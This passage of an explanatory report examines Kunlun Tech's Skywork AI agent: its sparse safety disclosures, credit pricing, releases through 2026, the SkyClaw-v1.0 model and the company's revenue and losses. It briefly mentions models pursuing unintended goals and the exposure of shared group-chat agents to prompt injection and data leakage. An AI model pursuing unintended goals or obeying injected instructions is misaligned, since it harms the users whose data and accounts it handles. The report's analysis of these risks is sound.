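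OpenAI's card has gaps too. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* criticizes it for saying nothing about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and for being vague about the security of the model itself. Still, a company considering ChatGPT agent could look up the 67% and decide to keep its client files disconnected, while Skywork AI's August documents gave customers no such figure.

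The 2025 AI Agent Index also doesn't cover Skywork. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents, including Manus and ChatGPT agent, from 95 candidates and recorded 45 facts about each, including details of sandboxing, approval steps and outside testing. They based the selection on autonomy, public interest and developer size, among other criteria, so Skywork's absence is not a judgment on its safety.

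The AI Agent Index also found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents and no outside testing for 23. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, although the researchers caution that the others may have undocumented safeguards. Four agents, not including Manus, had their own system cards. Leon Staufer, the study's lead author, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that developers were more open about capabilities than about safety, which suggested "a weaker form of safety washing".

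## Sales, prices and new versions up to December 2026

By the summer of 2026, Skywork could work with files on a Windows computer, run in the cloud around the clock and join a team's group chat. Kunlun's AI business grew quickly over the same period, but most of its income came from short video dramas, and the company's revenue figures don't show how much Skywork contributed.

### Subscriptions and credits

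Skywork sells subscriptions that come with credits, which users spend on tasks. According to *Skywork AI pricing*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, every action uses credits, and a deep research run over hundreds of pages uses far more than a quick edit. Free users get new credits at set intervals, and unused credits don't carry over. A paying user's monthly cost is the plan price plus any top-ups.

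Manus also used credits, while OpenAI gave subscribers a fixed number of Deep Research queries, which told them how many reports they could get. Credits make the cost of a long job harder to predict. The number of credits in Skywork and Manus plans is also not comparable, because each company sets its own rate for a task.

Revisions add to the cost. Skywork's heavy users go through more than 40 rounds on an average project, according to company figures in *昆仑万维天工3.1正式发布 两大新能力推动AI成果从Demo走向商用落地*, a June 2026 article in 证券时报 (Securities Times). For these users, the price of a first draft is a poor guide to the price of the finished work.

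### Two different 40% claims

At launch, Skywork AI said in a press release that its cost was 40% of OpenAI's. On Product Hunt, it promised costs "40% lower than similar tools", or 60% of what those tools cost. The claims could both be true if the "similar tools" were cheaper than OpenAI's, but Skywork didn't name them in the post.

It is also unclear whether "cost" means the subscription price, the price of one report or the company's own computing bill. OpenAI's original $200 plan included 100 Deep Research queries a month, or $2 per query for someone who used them all and wanted nothing else from ChatGPT. Forty percent of that is 80 cents, and 40% less is $1.20. But by the time Skywork launched, free ChatGPT users also had a few queries, so someone who needed one report a month would have paid OpenAI nothing. A heavy user might well have saved money with Skywork.

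Skywork AI might have meant computing costs, but it could not see OpenAI's. Neither claim is usable without a sample task and the number of credits it takes.

### New versions, September 2025 to July 2026

Kunlun's 2025 annual report (昆仑万维, 2026) lists the releases that followed the August 2025 research agent. In September, the international version gained AI Developer, a tool for people who can't program that builds and publishes a complete web application from a conversation.

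Around the same time, the company officially released its browser agent, which had been limited to invited testers in August. The agent imitates the way a person uses a browser and can carry a task across several websites, switching between a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode depending on the job. Kunlun also disclosed a safeguard, a sandbox built on VNC and CDP, which are standard technologies for viewing a remote screen and for controlling the Chrome browser. A sandbox can keep a compromised browser away from the user's computer, but it can't stop the agent from making unwanted posts through an account the user has logged in to.

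In January 2026 Skywork AI added video generation to the agent's work on documents and spreadsheets. Two releases in February changed where the agent works:

- Skywork Desktop is a Windows program that reads documents, spreadsheets, slides, pictures and videos on the user's own computer. It can summarize them, organize them and create new material, with several tasks running at once.
- SkyClaw runs entirely in the cloud and stays available day and night. Skywork AI built it by heavily reworking OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. It has more than 70 skills, works with messaging apps and learns the user's habits from past interactions.

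Kunlun promotes the desktop version as fully local, with no need to upload files. This would suit a company that doesn't want its accounts on someone else's server. But the agent could still send parts of a file's text to a language model elsewhere, so a cautious buyer would want to ask where the model runs.

In March, Skywork AI published six of its functions as separate modules, including those for slides, documents and spreadsheets. Other agents can use them, so a developer can have Skywork make a slide deck without adopting the whole product.

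Version 3.0 followed in May, and version 3.1 in June added two larger tools. One of them, Skywork Design, moves design work from the chat window to an unlimited canvas, where users can see all the pages of a website or app together. Users can upload a brand manual, and the agent applies its rules to every page. Skywork Design exports images, as well as Figma files whose layers designers can edit separately. Users can also send a finished design to the main service and turn it into web pages, slides or documents. Skywork AI didn't say whether slides made this way are easier to edit than the picture-based ones that Yang and colleagues tested.

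The other tool, Dynamic Workflows, splits a large job among dozens of sub-agents, or more than a hundred. A company might use it to rewrite the text of an entire website or move a large collection of files. Some sub-agents do the work and others check it, and an interrupted job can resume where it stopped. 证券时报 reported that Skywork AI expects the tool to shorten projects that used to be scheduled by the quarter to a few days. The company gave no error rate or timed example. The checkers may also miss the workers' mistakes, especially if they all run on the same base model.

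Version 3.2 came out on 2 July with Skywork Tags, which adds the agent to group chats on Slack, Feishu, DingTalk, Discord or Telegram. 凤凰网科技's *对标Claude：昆仑万维推出Skywork Tags，让AI Agent在工作群中参与协作* (2026) describes one shared agent per channel that reads the conversation and takes part in it. All members can follow its progress, and anyone can take over a task a colleague started. In the pet-monitor example, a founder could ask for a market study in the team's channel, and an engineer could correct the list of competing devices before the agent finished.

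Anthropic had introduced Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works as a permanent member of a Slack channel, only a week earlier. The similar name and the comparison with Claude suggest that Skywork AI was following Anthropic's marketing. The feature itself may predate Claude Tag, since the company said a 100-person team had used its shared agent heavily for several weeks. It also said the shared agent ended up outperforming private agents that individuals had carefully tuned, but it didn't say how it measured performance, so this is weak evidence that shared agents are better.

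If one member of a channel connects a private knowledge base to a shared agent, other members might be able to read it through the agent. A large Discord or Telegram group also exposes the agent to prompt injection.

In July the company also began selling Skywork Note, a device that records meetings and interviews and organizes what people said, according to 第一财经's *昆仑万维2026上半年营收同比增长43.55%至53.59亿，全栈AI战略进入商业兑现期* (2026). This is a company text that the business news site Yicai (第一财经) labelled as advertising. In early November, a summary of brokers' research still cited the agent's connection to common office tools as its recent progress. Skywork Tags had added roughly the same thing in July.

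### SkyClaw-v1.0, the model

On 26 May 2026 Kunlun released SkyClaw-v1.0, a base model that it advises developers to use in their own agents rather than as a chatbot. The model is separate from February's SkyClaw agent. It accepts up to a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) at a time, and prices start at 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) per million tokens. Kunlun trained it on artificial tasks, then with reinforcement learning on complete jobs.

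Kunlun claimed, based on three agent benchmarks, that SkyClaw-v1.0 beat models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and came close to Claude Opus 4.6. One of the benchmarks, Skywork-Claw-Bench, carries the company's own brand. *当 SkyClaw-v1.0 说「专攻 Agent」，它到底在卖什么？*, an article on the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), points out that all the models Kunlun chose for comparison had published scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in existing software, but SkyClaw-v1.0 had not.

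The reporter had already tried the model in an agent called Hermes, where it built a work timer and a household budget app in one attempt each. It also added sensible details that the reporter hadn't asked for, such as showing the timer's countdown in the browser tab.

Because the score was missing, the reporter also tested the model on existing code, and it was less reliable there. Asked to change a component's default size from 90 to 60 and update two documents, the model corrected the code and one document. It missed a passage in the other because the instructions pointed to the wrong section and it didn't search further. It also left in an unrelated file change that a routine command had made. On a harder task, it correctly found that a function it was supposed to add already existed, and left the working code alone.

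One person ran these tests on a handful of tasks, but the results are consistent with the missing SWE-bench score. The tests cover only the model, so Skywork's customers would need to know which model their agent uses before drawing conclusions from them.

In February, Kunlun required its own staff to program with American tools, either OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and threatened to dismiss the weakest performers, according to DoNews' *昆仑万维*, a page of news summaries. SkyClaw-v1.0 came out three months later, so the requirement was not a judgment of that model.

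### What the $800 million includes

On 2 July 2026, the day it released version 3.2, Kunlun announced that its AI business had passed $800 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in the second quarter. 证券时报's *昆仑万维：天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元* reports that short dramas accounted for more than $700 million and all AI tools together for more than $100 million. Kunlun gave no figure for Skywork. A longer company text, 每经网's *天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元，向中国首个非BAT10亿美元ARR的AI公司迈进* (2026), lists Skywork, the music service Mureka and the drama app DramaWave as sources of revenue.

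Kunlun calls its whole AI division Tiangong AI, and Skywork's Chinese name is Tiangong Super Agent, so the two are easy to confuse. A headline about Tiangong's $800 million refers to the division, and most of that money comes from people paying to watch short dramas on their phones.

ARR usually means current subscription income projected over a year. Kunlun appears to calculate it by multiplying one month's billings by twelve. At the end of 2025 its drama platforms billed almost $36 million a month, or about $430 million a year, and the company reported an ARR of more than $400 million. In early 2026 it reported monthly billings of over $48 million and an ARR of more than $570 million, which is consistent with the same calculation. Viewers can easily stop paying, so this income is less secure than income from year-long software contracts.

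The method also gives much higher figures than the accounts when a business is growing fast. DoNews put Kunlun's actual revenue from AI short dramas in 2025 at 1.617 billion yuan, while the year-end ARR was equivalent to about 2.8 billion yuan.

In June, Kunlun said that Skywork's revenue had tripled within a month of the release of version 3.0. It gave no starting figure, and a small business can triple its sales with a few large customers or a discount. The July announcement implies a rough upper limit. If the tools' ARR was only just over $100 million, they brought in about $8.3 million a month in total. Mureka and other tools must have earned part of that, so Skywork was making less than $8.3 million a month after tripling and less than $3 million before.

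Kunlun has also said little about how many people use Skywork. Its annual report gives 284 million monthly users for its Opera browser, but says only that Skywork quickly won recognition in the market. The average of 40 rounds per project comes from a group of heavy users that the company chose. The average is probably high partly because some people rely on the product for long jobs and partly because the agent needs many corrections.

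### Kunlun's accounts

Kunlun's accounts provide firmer figures for the company as a whole, but not for Skywork. Revenue rose 44.78% to 8.198 billion yuan in 2025, and the loss attributable to shareholders was 1.593 billion yuan. The 1.726 billion figure in the DoNews summary is close to the loss excluding one-off items, which is 1.725 billion yuan in the annual report.

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from 第一财经's *昆仑万维：上半年净利润10.88亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). Those for the third quarter and the first nine months come from Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which is AI-generated but whose main numbers agree with Chinese press reports.

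| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Profit or loss for shareholders | Result without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.198 | −1.593 | −1.725 |
| First half of 2026 | 5.359 | +1.088 | −0.457 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.578 | −1.085 | −1.088 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 8.937 | +0.003 | −1.546 |

The profit in the first half of 2026 came from investments. In April, outside investors put money into Kunlun's AI chip company, which reduced Kunlun's stake to 48.6% and took the business off its consolidated books. A company that loses control of a subsidiary can record a gain on the shares it keeps. Quartr attributes most of the 1.596 billion yuan of investment income in the first nine months to such a transaction, almost certainly this one. Excluding one-off items, Kunlun lost money in every period in the table.

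Marketing is the main reason. Selling expenses rose 81.53% in 2025 to 4.182 billion yuan, according to 张 and 陈 (2026) in *昆仑万维（300418.SZ）年报及 1 季报点评*, a note for the brokerage Guosen Securities. That was about half of revenue and two and a half times what Kunlun spent on research and development. In the third quarter of 2026, selling expenses reached 69.3% of revenue, according to 中财网's *昆仑万维AI短剧放量驱动收入高增 毛利率跃升扭亏可期* (2026). With a gross margin of 74.41%, Kunlun spent about 26 of every 100 yuan of revenue on providing its products and 69 on selling them, leaving about 5 for research, administration and everything else.

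In the first nine months, the Tiangong AI division's revenue rose 168.29% to 4.321 billion yuan, almost half of the company's total, according to 每经网's *昆仑万维三季报出炉* (2026). Drama billings approached $100 million in September.

Some analysts expect the spending to pay off soon. *昆仑万维(300418)：26Q3收入维持高速增长 9月短剧月流水近1亿美元 AI大幅提升产能效率* (陈, 陈 and 赵, 2026) forecasts earnings of 0.20 yuan per share for 2026, or about 250 million yuan in total. Kunlun had earned less than 3 million yuan by the end of September, so it would have to earn nearly all of that in the fourth quarter, after losing more than a billion in the third. Another investment gain could cover this, but without one the core business would have to recover very abruptly.

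Skywork has a supporting role in these plans. The strategy Kunlun announced in March 2026 is based on four families of AI models and three platforms, for short dramas, music and games. The office agent is not one of the three platforms, although Kunlun still describes it as the core of a future "operating system" for one-person companies. Kunlun also still advertises with its old test results, and in its annual report, published in April 2026, it repeated the false claim of an industry record on BrowseComp.
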